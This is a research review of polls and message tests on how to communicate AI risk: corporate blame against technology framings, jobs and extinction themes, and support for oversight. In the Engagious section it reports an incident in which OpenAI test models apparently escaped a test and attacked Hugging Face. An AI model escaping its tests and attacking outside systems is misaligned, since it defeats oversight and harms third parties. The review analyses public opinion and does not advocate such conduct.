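None of the 32 texts warned that AI could escape human control, so the experiment could not have compared a corporate framing with that kind of technology framing even if FrameWorks had published everything. People who had worried about a takeover seemed reassured when they read that AI isn't conscious. FrameWorks wants to move people away from such fears and counts this as a success, but a campaigner who wants the public to take loss of control seriously would count it as a failure. In August 2026 the institute followed its report with a toolkit for advocates,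 *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*.

### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues compared 18 messages in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), on six themes: children, existential risk (the danger that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which seeks to mobilise the public on AI risks. They want a public movement that begins with everyday harms and ends in rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. Most of their paper argues for this strategy on psychological grounds, so they were hoping for the result they got.

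On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans took part in an online test that used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random. For each question, they picked the most and the least compelling message as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw each message 3.3 times on average.

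A message scores zero if people pick it as best and as worst equally often. If it appeared 100 times and people chose it as best 40 times and as worst 10 times, its balance would be +30. Having to choose prevents respondents from giving everything a high mark, a weakness of rating scales, but it makes the scores entirely relative. Every question produces one best and one worst pick, so these cancel out across all 18 messages. Some messages must therefore win and others lose, whether all of them would move people to act or none would.

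Messages about jobs ranked first. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Those about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk ranked last overall.

Trippenbach and colleagues say in their abstract that existential risk was the lowest theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction did better, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so a catastrophic subject that isn't an everyday worry evidently doesn't have to come last.

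Each theme also had only three messages. One mental health message, in which a chatbot therapist leaves the speaker doubting what is real, did so badly that the theme's average would have risen to zero without it. Using a different set of three extinction messages might have changed that theme's average just as much.

None of the six themes that Trippenbach and colleagues compare is about the power, motives or conduct of AI companies, so their test does not rank corporate power. The closest theme, inequality, did poorly overall, though people aged 25 to 34 liked it best. A message about jobs or inequality could still mention a greedy employer. But while they also compare styles, such as stating a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story, they do not compare messages that blame companies with messages that don't.

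This gap is surprising because Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people see AI as part of an economic and social system that already works against them. In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. A focus group participant from Illinois complained that rich people and "tech bros" just see "dollar signs". If this grievance is as strong as Trippenbach and colleagues believe, messages about inequality should have done better, unless they work only when they also name someone to blame.

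People in the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but they rarely connected the risk to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Blaming a company might help, since it gives people somebody else to hold responsible. But they might also agree that the company is greedy and still think retraining is up to them.

### Sixteen concerns, rated one at a time

The organisation Clearer Thinking asked about each fear separately, which avoided forced trade-offs. Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that 403 Americans, recruited in October 2025 through the organisation's own platform, rated 16 concerns in random order from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The researchers had compiled the list from worries they found online or had heard people express. The table ranks the concerns by average rating and gives the main actor in each concern's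 one-sentence definition, which every respondent saw.

| Rank | Concern | Main actor in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation | AI, including swarms of bots |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation | AI |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Regimes or powerful entities |
| 4 | Job losses | Automated AI systems |
| 5 | Concentration of power | Individuals, corporations or governments |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | The weapons |
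| 7 | Ceding control to AI | Automated AIs |
| 8 | Ideological bias | AI systems |
| 9 | Plagiarism | AIs |
| 10 | Bias and discrimination | AI trained on biased data |
| 11 | Inequality | Wealthy or influential parties |
| 12 | Secret use of AI | People passing off AI work as their own |
| 13 | Superintelligence | An AI that far surpasses humans |
| 14 | Low-quality content | None |
| 15 | Relationships with AI | AI companions |
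| 16 | Suffering of AI systems | Humans who use or control them |

Concentration of power came fifth, eight places above superintelligence. Its definition is the only one of the sixteen that mentions corporations, but it lists them alongside individuals and governments, so someone afraid of an all-powerful state could have given it the same rating as someone afraid of an AI company. About half the respondents also read a longer description in which a company with the equivalent of a billion obedient workers reshapes society as it chooses. That is closer to a corporate framing, but much of the fear would remain if a public laboratory had the same workforce.

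Nothing on the list covers reckless racing or the failure of self-regulation. Profit appears only in the eleventh-ranked item, inequality, as one of the gains that widen it. The ninth-ranked item, plagiarism, describes AIs using creative work without permission. In Britain, the message that accused US tech firms of taking such work scored higher than the four messages it was tested against. The two studies used different countries, questions and competing items, so blaming companies rather than AIs may not explain the difference.

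The order of the concerns below the top three is also uncertain, because many of their confidence intervals overlap. *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M.'s shorter account of the same study, describes the twelve concerns between the top three and AI suffering as closely clustered. But Travis M. found that the top three were clearly ahead of the bottom twelve, so people were less worried about concentrated power than about misinformation, scams or authoritarian control.

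The overlapping intervals somewhat overstate the uncertainty in the ranking, because the same people rated every concern. People who rated one concern highly tended to rate the others highly too, with an average correlation of 0.48. If two ratings have the same spread, that correlation makes the margin of error on their difference about 28% smaller than it would be if separate groups had rated them. The gap between fifth and thirteenth place may be real but still be only a small fraction of a point.

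Conservatives in the study were less worried than progressives about inequality (a correlation of −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers) and slightly less worried about bias and discrimination. Travis M. reports no such link for concentration of power. Perhaps complaints about companies' power appeal across party lines more than complaints about their wealth. But the study reported only correlations stronger than 0.15, so it could have left out a weaker political divide over power.

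The longer descriptions also served as a small randomised test of whether detail increases worry. On a scale from 0 to 4, people who read them were on average 0.14 points more concerned than people who saw only the short definitions. Travis M. could not distinguish this from zero and concludes that detail makes no meaningful difference. That conclusion is too strong, because the increase is 3.5% of the scale, about the size of several effects that FrameWorks published in support of its advice. A study with 200 people in each group can easily miss an effect that small.

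### Why extinction can rank low

Extinction's low rank in the MaxDiff test is a poor argument for attacking companies. Messages about jobs and children did best, while inequality, the theme closest to corporate power, did poorly.

The scoring method also matters. The British Long-term message came fourth of five, yet its average rating was 70 out of 100. If the same listeners had instead picked the best and worst of the five messages, the public might have seemed to reject it.

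People may also rank extinction low for reasons that blaming AI companies would not address. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that the most common theme in objectors' comments was that other priorities mattered more. Several objectors found the comparison with nuclear war exaggerated.

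Vividness is another possible reason. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an earlier experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about an AI risk, such as a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. All the stories raised concern, but stories about an individual victim raised it slightly more than stories that used statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. A laid-off worker or a child in danger is easier to picture than the end of humanity. A campaigner could make extinction more vivid by describing a victim, without accusing any company.

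The subject of a message and its culprit are separate choices. A warning about extinction, for example, can blame companies for racing towards it or blame nobody. Suppose a jobs message scores 60 without a culprit and 61 with one, while an extinction message scores 45 without and 55 with. The jobs message scores higher either way, but blaming companies adds ten points to the extinction message and only one to the jobs message. A test of only the versions without a culprit would find 60 against 45, and it would find the same if blaming companies made both messages worse.

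Messages that attack the powerful can do well in tests. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that a statement accusing AI of installing "a rich and powerful elite" had one of the two highest net agreement scores among the statements tested on American voters. That statement also invokes the working man's liberty and the country's ideals, so the attack on the elite may be only part of the reason it scored well.

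## Tests of warnings from company heads and other public figures

Campaigners who want the public to take catastrophic AI risks seriously often point out that the heads of AI companies have warned about those risks. This argument is awkward for campaigners who also blame the companies, because listeners who are told not to trust the companies may wonder why they should believe the people who run them.

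Criticism of AI companies can be consistent with citing their leaders' warnings, because people tend to believe admissions that go against the speaker's interest. A car maker who says his brakes might fail, for example, has no obvious reason to lie. But AI leaders may gain from a frightening claim, since a product that could end civilisation also sounds powerful to investors. Someone who already thinks the companies are greedy could therefore take the warning as an honest admission or as a sales pitch.

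People can also believe a warning from someone they don't trust to manage the risk. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the American polling and communications firm Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 adults open-ended audio questions in March and April 2026 and recorded their spoken answers. One question quoted Elon Musk, the owner of the AI company xAI, calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", and then asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. A majority did not, and several pointed out unprompted that he was building the technology he warned about. Slingshot says the warning still "landed with many respondents", but it did not ask people whether they believed it. The firm also handled the launch of a think tank that wants regulation to reduce catastrophic risk, according to Slingshot Strategies' *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute*.

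At least one voter has used the company heads' argument without prompting, writing in the comments section of an Institute for Family Studies survey that AI was a mistake and that "the creators of it have said so themselves".

### Two rounds of focus groups

Engagious, an American messaging firm, tested the argument on conservatives and liberals in the summer of 2026. The firm also runs the Swing Voter Project, a monthly series of online focus groups with the broadcaster NPR as a partner (*5 takeaways from a year of listening to swing voters*, NPR, 2026). Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of dial-tested focus groups, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Both rounds included men and women from each political group.

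Engagious thought a message should start with problems people already worry about, use the credibility this earns to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as a reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

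Engagious then rewrote the script, replacing the three company heads with the story of a recent event. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped the test and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them, and they brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. The firm had not foreseen that it would need a real example, and it now recommends a message in four steps:

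1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem: the Hugging Face incident.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI becoming a threat by itself.
4. Government action: six specific measures, which the script says are needed because the leading companies do not take safety seriously.

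The last step includes a corporate argument, that self-regulation has failed. The Hugging Face story is harder to classify. It is mainly a technology framing, because a model that escaped from a public laboratory would be just as frightening, but it also shows a company losing control of its own product. It suits a campaign against the companies better than the first script did, because the campaigner in August could point to something that had gone wrong at one of them, instead of having to ask people to believe the company heads, as in July. Engagious does not report whether participants blamed OpenAI or the model.

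The story also helps to answer the British participants who dismissed the warning about runaway AI as scaremongering, because it describes an actual case of a model getting out of a test. But Booth notes that the immediate consequences were limited, so a sceptic could still doubt that anything worse will follow.

### Why conservatives may have discounted the company heads

Engagious does not explain why the three names failed with conservatives. National polls suggest that distrust of AI companies, an obvious possible explanation, is less common among Republicans than among Democrats. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, Republicans were significantly more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies (Axios, 2026). OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses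 to use AI responsibly and that Republicans are the most trusting political group.

Conservatives should have been easier to persuade if trust in the companies made their leaders' warnings more effective. Trust may instead weaken the warnings, because someone who trusts OpenAI may assume it has the danger under control. Or conservatives may have been more doubtful about catastrophe to begin with, in which case a different speaker might have done no better.

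People may also trust a company but dislike its boss. Common Dreams (2026) reported a CNBC poll of Americans aged 18 to 34 in which more than two-thirds distrusted each of several technology chief executives, including all three men in the script. According to TechSpot, 31% trusted Altman, 30% trusted Musk and 24% trusted Amodei. These figures cover young adults of all political views together, so they cannot explain why conservatives and liberals differed.

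Many listeners may not have known who was speaking, and a stranger's name adds little authority to a warning. In April 2026, 31% of US adults told the survey firm Verasight that they were not familiar with Altman, while 28% viewed him unfavourably and 18% favourably (*Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is*, 2026). Musk is much better known, but strong feelings about him can dominate the discussion. Slingshot found that people's opinions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, depended more on how they already felt about Musk than on the product. Because the first script cited all three men together, Engagious could not tell whether one of them had made the other two less persuasive.

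Some people may object to any script that quotes company heads in support of new laws. Voters said by 54% to 15% that technology chief executives should stay out of politics entirely, according to *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, from the think tank Rainey Center.

An academic might have been a better choice. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which is hosted on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. University AI researchers were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, and international bodies also did well. But one in five adults trusted nobody, as did 29% of conservatives. A message about a past incident may work better with these people because they don't have to accept anyone's authority about the future.

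They do have to believe that the attack happened. Part of the evidence came from OpenAI, which admitted that its models were responsible, and part came from Hugging Face, which had reported the attack before it knew whose models were behind it. Conservatives who would not accept Altman's prediction about AI were apparently willing to accept his company's account of the attack. That makes sense because, unlike a forecast, an admission about last month can be checked.

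Speakers can still raise concern if they have time to make an argument. A full argument gives listeners reasons they can examine, unlike a line in a script saying that Sam Altman is worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* describes a survey of people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of the probability of existential risk, if companies and governments let advanced AI develop unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Estimates tended to rise more among people who were less familiar with the subject beforehand (a correlation of −0.38). The survey had no control group, and the attendees had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk and already put the danger at 50%.

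### Several changes at once

Engagious credits the Hugging Face story for the improvement in August, but the script also changed in other ways. The July script claimed that AI was making people dumber. This did poorly because people who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber, although they did worry about children. In August the firm replaced this with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, especially with liberals. The new script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. That admission alone could have made sceptics more receptive, and it may be why so many participants started naming films.

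Even if replacing the company heads with an incident had been the only change, the script may have improved either because it gained a good story or because it lost three unhelpful names. To separate these explanations, Engagious would have to randomly assign people to at least three versions: one with the names, one with the story and one with neither.

The two rounds also do not fall neatly before and after news of the incident. Engagious says the full extent of the incident emerged between the rounds, but OpenAI had disclosed it on 21 July, a week before the first round, so some July participants could already have heard about it. By August, people had seen several more weeks of news about AI, whether or not they remembered this story.

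Engagious does not publish scores, the number of participants, or how the effect divided between conservatives and liberals. If each round had four groups of ten, which would be typical for focus groups, 20 conservatives would have heard about the company heads and 20, presumably different people, about Hugging Face. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the difference between the rounds would be 1.96 × 25 × √(2/20), or 15.5 points. A sizable effect might be larger than that, but nobody outside the firm can tell without the scores.

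The report names no sponsor. Engagious has a commercial interest in the result because it sells this kind of work. Its website promises to "test, refine, and validate" a client's message, and a second round that fixes the first round's problem is good advertising for that. The participants may still have been horrified. The result is a promising idea for a randomised test, and probably a better one than the firm would have thought of without the groups.

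Engagious also tested an opposing script, which Diffusion's British survey did not. The script promised rapid gains in health, longevity, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of these promises, doubted that AI would solve the energy problem it creates, and did not see it as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Engagious concludes that the arguments were weak. That may be right, but Engagious does not say who wrote the script, and the AI industry might write a more modest and believable one.

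### Rules for people who don't fear catastrophe

The first round produced a finding that does not depend on comparing the scripts. Participants supported all six of the proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The measures were:

- testing of AI systems for risks by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reporting of worrying incidents by AI companies
- a "kill switch" for turning AI off in a crisis
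- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

The Institute for Family Studies asked American voters which harms should bring major fines or penalties for AI companies. Support was almost the same for an AI system that goes rogue and shuts down a power plant (69%) as for a chatbot that persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide (70%). Voters could support penalties for the power plant shutdown without thinking such an event was likely.

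Larger surveys also find broad support for specific rules. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 89% of adults supported mandatory disclosure of safety tests, 89% supported independent review before release, and 80% supported federal power to block a risky system. Support is already so high that a message could raise it only a little. A campaigner might still want people to fear catastrophe so that they care enough to vote on the issue or call a politician, but Engagious doesn't report whether fear has that effect.

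The firm reported that conservatives accepted government regulation "grudgingly". They preferred the specific measures to the idea of "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Campaigners addressing conservatives might therefore do better to describe the kill switch and leave out the word "regulation".

The Bryson Gillette survey suggests that the word "regulation" may not be so harmful. Republican respondents gave more support to "heavily regulated development" than to regulating AI like software or like pharmaceuticals. The comparison isn't exact, since none of those three options is as concrete as a kill switch, and these Republicans had not just spent an evening talking about bureaucracy with other conservatives. But the survey has a much larger sample, and it does not show Republicans rejecting regulation in general.

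Some liberals liked the measures but had the opposite worry, that companies would flout them or the government would enforce them incompetently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Such distrust extends well beyond these focus groups. It also complicates the corporate argument, because a campaigner who convinces listeners that powerful companies ignore the rules also gives them more reason to doubt that a new rule will restrain those companies.

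Conservatives worried more than liberals about China and other countries obtaining chips and using them against the United States. Some of the conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unrestrained. The industry often raises this worry against regulation, but it led most of these men to support a more ambitious form of regulation, a binding international agreement.

### Five quotations without names

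Engagious tested warnings with the names of the people who gave them, while the Institute for Family Studies removed the names. The institute is a conservative research group that promotes marriage and family life, and the heads of its Family First Technology and Pronatalism initiatives wrote its report. It had already campaigned against federal preemption, which would stop states from regulating AI. The institute says it tried to word its questions neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry.

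For its January 2026 report, the institute surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with a national sample and larger samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. Voters read five statements in random order, without being told who had made them. The table gives the national results.

| Speaker | Argument | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must develop moral discernment and design systems that reflect justice and reverence for life | 60% | not stated |
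| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI is against the working man and installs a rich and powerful elite | 44% | not stated |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up scientific progress and greatly improve life | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks, investor and Trump's AI "czar" | America must cut red tape and help its companies win | 35% | 21% |
| Marc Andreessen, AI investor | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% | 31% |

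The institute concludes that calls for careful stewardship, and even condemnation, appeal more than lavish praise of AI. The figures support this for these five statements, but they provide less evidence about blaming companies, because none of the five accuses an AI company of anything. The pope says that the builders of AI have a duty, but not that they have neglected it. Hawley comes closest to blaming companies, but he says that AI itself is working to install the elite. Stone advises campaigners never to make AI the actor in this way, yet Hawley's statement still beat all three optimistic ones.

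Still, only 44% of voters agreed with Hawley's statement, 16 points fewer than agreed with the pope's. Justice and reverence for life are hard to disagree with, whereas Hawley makes a sweeping claim about what AI is doing to America, so the gap may not mean that voters prefer a moral appeal to an attack. Hawley's net agreement, the share who agree minus the share who disagree, was higher than Altman's 20 points, so at most about 24% disagreed with him. At least about 32% of voters therefore took neither side on his statement, compared with 44% on Altman's.

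The institute tested an optimistic statement from Altman without attaching his name, so the result doesn't show how his warnings perform. People were judging a promise of scientific progress, and they liked it more than the other two favourable statements. This suggests that hopeful arguments about AI can do reasonably well if they focus on something useful.

Neither study tested whether a famous name makes a warning more or less convincing. Researchers could test this by showing people the same warning about AI, randomly attributed to Altman, a university researcher or nobody. Comparing how conservatives respond to the three versions would show whether they reject the warning because it comes from Altman or because of what it says.

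### What Trump and Harris voters wanted from candidates

The institute does not report reactions to the five statements separately for Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, so the test cannot show whether Hawley's attack on a rich elite appealed across party lines. The institute does compare the two groups on policies and candidates, grouping conservative nonvoters with Trump voters and liberal nonvoters with Harris voters.

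In a randomised experiment, each person was told about a Republican or Democratic candidate who held one position on AI, and said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harms to children. This is good evidence that holding companies responsible can appeal to both groups, although a policy about harm to children would probably be popular whoever caused the harm.

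Harris and Trump voters differed more over preemption. Harris voters opposed candidates who supported it. Trump voters were roughly neutral nationally. In the states Trump won most heavily, they turned against Republican candidates who supported it, but in strongly Democratic states they favoured such candidates.

The Institute for Family Studies' summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, makes the opposition sound broader than the full report shows. The report found, at most, "extremely modest negative effects" in Republican states for candidates who supported data centres. Its strong result is about preemption, which a Trump voter in Louisiana could dislike because it helps AI companies or because it lets Washington overrule Louisiana.

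## Tests of the claim that companies are racing and cannot police themselves

Campaigners who say that AI companies cannot police themselves usually want someone else to do it. Pollsters have often asked Americans whether they support outside oversight, but less often whether they agree that the companies cannot police themselves. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of AI on 10 and 11 June 2026, using eight different wordings. A majority backed oversight in every wording, with support ranging from 59% to 78%.

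The institute is a pro-regulation think tank whose launch Slingshot handled. It wrote the questions itself and drew its sample from online panels that people choose to join. In 2023 it had YouGov repeat some of its questions, and it reports that the answers matched closely. This is reassuring about the panel, but it doesn't address how the June questions were worded.

### The eight wordings

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full text of each question. In five of them, people chose between two approaches. In the other three, marked "Objection" in the table, they supported or opposed a single proposal after reading arguments for and against it.

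| Oversight option (question number) | Lighter touch, or objection | For oversight | Against | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety measures (26) | No regulation; users alone answer for illegal activity | 78% | 8% | 82% | 77% |
| Bill requiring safety tests before release (31) | Objection: slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% |
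| Focus on safety review (14) | Help American companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% | 74% | 62% |
| Formal review, like that for new drugs (15) | Companies mostly test their own models | 68% | 20% | 76% | 64% |
| Required government review (13) | Companies choose whether to submit models | 65% | 22% | 70% | 62% |
| Formal review under an executive order (12) | Objection: red tape, slower innovation, too much official control | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% |
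| Government-led safety standards (16) | Companies set and check their own standards | 62% | 24% | 67% | 61% |
| Government testing for national security risks (11) | Objection: influence over private firms, slower American development | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% |

The institute says it mostly used forced choices that paired each option "against its strongest objection". The question with the best result was an exception, because its rival option had no stated benefit. In that question, 78% chose safety measures that would stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control. Support was lower, at 59% to 71%, but still a comfortable majority in the three questions that spelled out an objection.

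### Does it help to mention self-regulation?

In three of the eight questions, the alternative to oversight was some form of self-regulation. Support for oversight averaged 65% in those three and 68% in the other five, so offering self-regulation as the alternative did not make oversight more popular. Company-led standards drew 24%, the largest share for any alternative to oversight in the eight questions. That question opened with the argument that AI companies understand the technology best, and some people evidently find that argument reasonable.

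None of the eight questions describes the companies as greedy or reckless. Five mention speed, but always as a good thing that regulation might endanger. The survey shows that most voters don't want self-regulation when a pollster offers it, but it can't show whether telling people that self-regulation will fail changes their minds.

Two of the questions are nearly comparable, because both propose a formal safety review. One offers self-testing by companies as the alternative, and the other asks only for support or opposition. Overall support is similar, at 68% and 65%, but when the alternative is self-testing, support is 12 points higher among Democrats and 2 points lower among Republicans. This may be because the argument against companies works mainly on the left. Democrats may also have been reacting against the White House, because the second question attributes the review to "White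 House officials" and 86% of the Democrats in the sample strongly disapproved of President Trump's performance.

Two other statements in the survey allow a slightly more direct comparison between blaming the companies and fearing the technology. Voters agreed by 84% to 7% that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it becomes more powerful and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. They agreed by 82% to 8% that AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans until the companies can show they can control them. Mentioning companies made no visible difference, but agreement was so high that there was little room for one, and acquiescence bias probably inflated agreement with both statements.

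The institute calls partisan differences "negligible" and says the widest gap in the study is 11 points, on export controls. But its figures show gaps of 12 points on two of the eight wordings and 17 points on whether to prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation. One of its chart headings claims that every oversight measure it tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but in four of the five forced choices, only 61% to 64% of Republicans chose oversight. Republicans favour oversight in all eight wordings, though less strongly than the institute suggests when the choice is between government and companies.

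### Who saw which wording?

The AI Policy Institute mentions "split-sample experiments", in which different people see different wordings, when describing its method, but its published results suggest that everybody saw all eight. Those results list a smaller number of respondents for questions that only some people answered, such as the 823 who reported their 2024 vote, but not for any of the eight. The institute's website also gives the full sample of 1,007 as the number of respondents for the chart comparing the eight.

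If so, the eight majorities are not independent confirmations. Somebody who had just chosen required review over voluntary review might well pick government standards over company standards to be consistent. Question order may matter too. If the institute asked the questions in the order it published them, the wording with the lowest support came first of the eight and the two with the highest came last, after the statements about losing control. Part of the 19-point range could come from the wording, and part from people having read more about danger by the end.

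The margin of error of ±4.2 points, which matches a simple random sample of about 544 people, applies to a single percentage. The margin on the difference between two results in the 60s is about 4 points if the same people answered both questions and their answers had an assumed correlation of 0.5 (1.96 × √(2 × 0.23 × 0.5 / 544)). It is nearly 6 points if their answers were unrelated. By either margin, the 78% for mandatory measures is higher than every other result, while the difference between required review (65%) and government-led standards (62%) could easily be chance. If separate halves of the sample answered the two questions, the margin would be about 8 points.

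### Self-regulation in a randomised experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a stronger design, a conjoint experiment, to measure how much self-regulation matters to people. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States, pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. They randomly varied whether each proposal put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international. This design shows how much each feature affects the choice when the others vary too.

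Putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of winning by 12 percentage points compared with putting innovation first. Putting governments in charge instead of firms raised it by only about 3 points. American, British, German and Chinese respondents preferred governments, while Brazilians slightly preferred firms. For AI in the workplace, respondents across the seven countries had no clear preference between the two. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute rejected company-led standards by 62% to 24%, but they may not give the issue much weight when they also have to consider safety.

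Lundgren and Tallberg also found that trust in technology firms had no significant association with support for regulating AI, while people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive. The finding on trust fits poorly with the theory that distrust of companies drives demand for regulation. But their analysis compared people with similar views of the risk, so if distrusting the companies makes AI seem more dangerous, it would miss some of the effect of distrust.

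Many Americans doubt that the industry writes rules for the public's benefit. In July 2026, 43% told Verasight that industry-drafted regulations are designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% said they are designed mainly to protect the public. A campaigner who makes this argument will be telling many listeners what they already believe.

### Speed and superintelligence

The complaint about racing has been tested even less, although pollsters often ask about the pace of AI. In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, half of whom thought AI was developing too fast. Voters in both parties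 thought the public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide AI's future. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had opposed when he ran for Congress. AI came last of 13 issues that voters said they cared about.

A Fox News poll asked voters to choose between a careful approach to AI development that manages risks to the United States and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten preferred the careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid development (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). A Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly surveyed 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December 2025, mostly by telephone, with a margin of error of ±3 points. Republicans, men, conservatives and people over 65 were more likely to prefer speed, but a majority of every group favoured caution.

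The wording makes caution easy to choose, because voters were not told that being careful might mean falling behind. Some may have assumed that America could be careful and still win. Neither option was worded to blame the companies, either. Voters in the same poll were divided over who should oversee AI, and 28% chose the technology industry, so wanting caution did not always mean distrusting the industry.

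In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about companies building superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026) reports the results, published in October, in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. 58% of voters surveyed opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

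The 58% may oppose companies building such a system, or they may oppose anyone building it. Asking half the sample about a government laboratory instead would have helped separate the two. The belief that humans would lose control suggests that much of the worry is about the system itself.

Opposition also depends on what the pollster proposes. In a Data for Progress poll reported by Common Dreams, 68% of likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently, while 25% opposed it. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred guardrails to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. A person could consistently support the bill when it is the only proposal and choose guardrails when they are also an option. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a September 2026 poll, similarly describes Americans as wanting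 to slow development but not stop it.

Nobody appears to have published a randomised test comparing a message about companies racing recklessly with a plain warning about the technology. In a simple test, one group would read that AI could escape human control, and another would read the same warning plus a sentence about companies cutting corners to beat their rivals. Ideally, half of each group would then read the industry's reply, because a message about a race may lead people to ask who else is in it.

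### The reply that the race is with China

The industry answers that the race that matters is with China, so slowing American companies would hand China the lead. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. His firm funded a website warning that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China is "to outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. Trump has also resisted calls for a slowdown on these grounds.

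Companies that make this argument stand to gain from lighter rules, but the argument could still be right. If a dangerous system is possible and only American companies stop, somebody else may build it, and Americans would then have less influence over how it works. Transformer disputes the premise. It says China's main AI strategy concentrates on applying AI across the economy and does not mention superintelligence. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks.

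Many Americans care about staying ahead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 people surveyed in spring 2025 rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. The same share rated their concern about China becoming the leader at 6 or more. Feeling was weaker in a more recent survey, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). In June 2026, 43% said American leadership was extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. Only 12% thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead. Warnings about losing the lead may therefore puzzle people who think the United States has already lost it.

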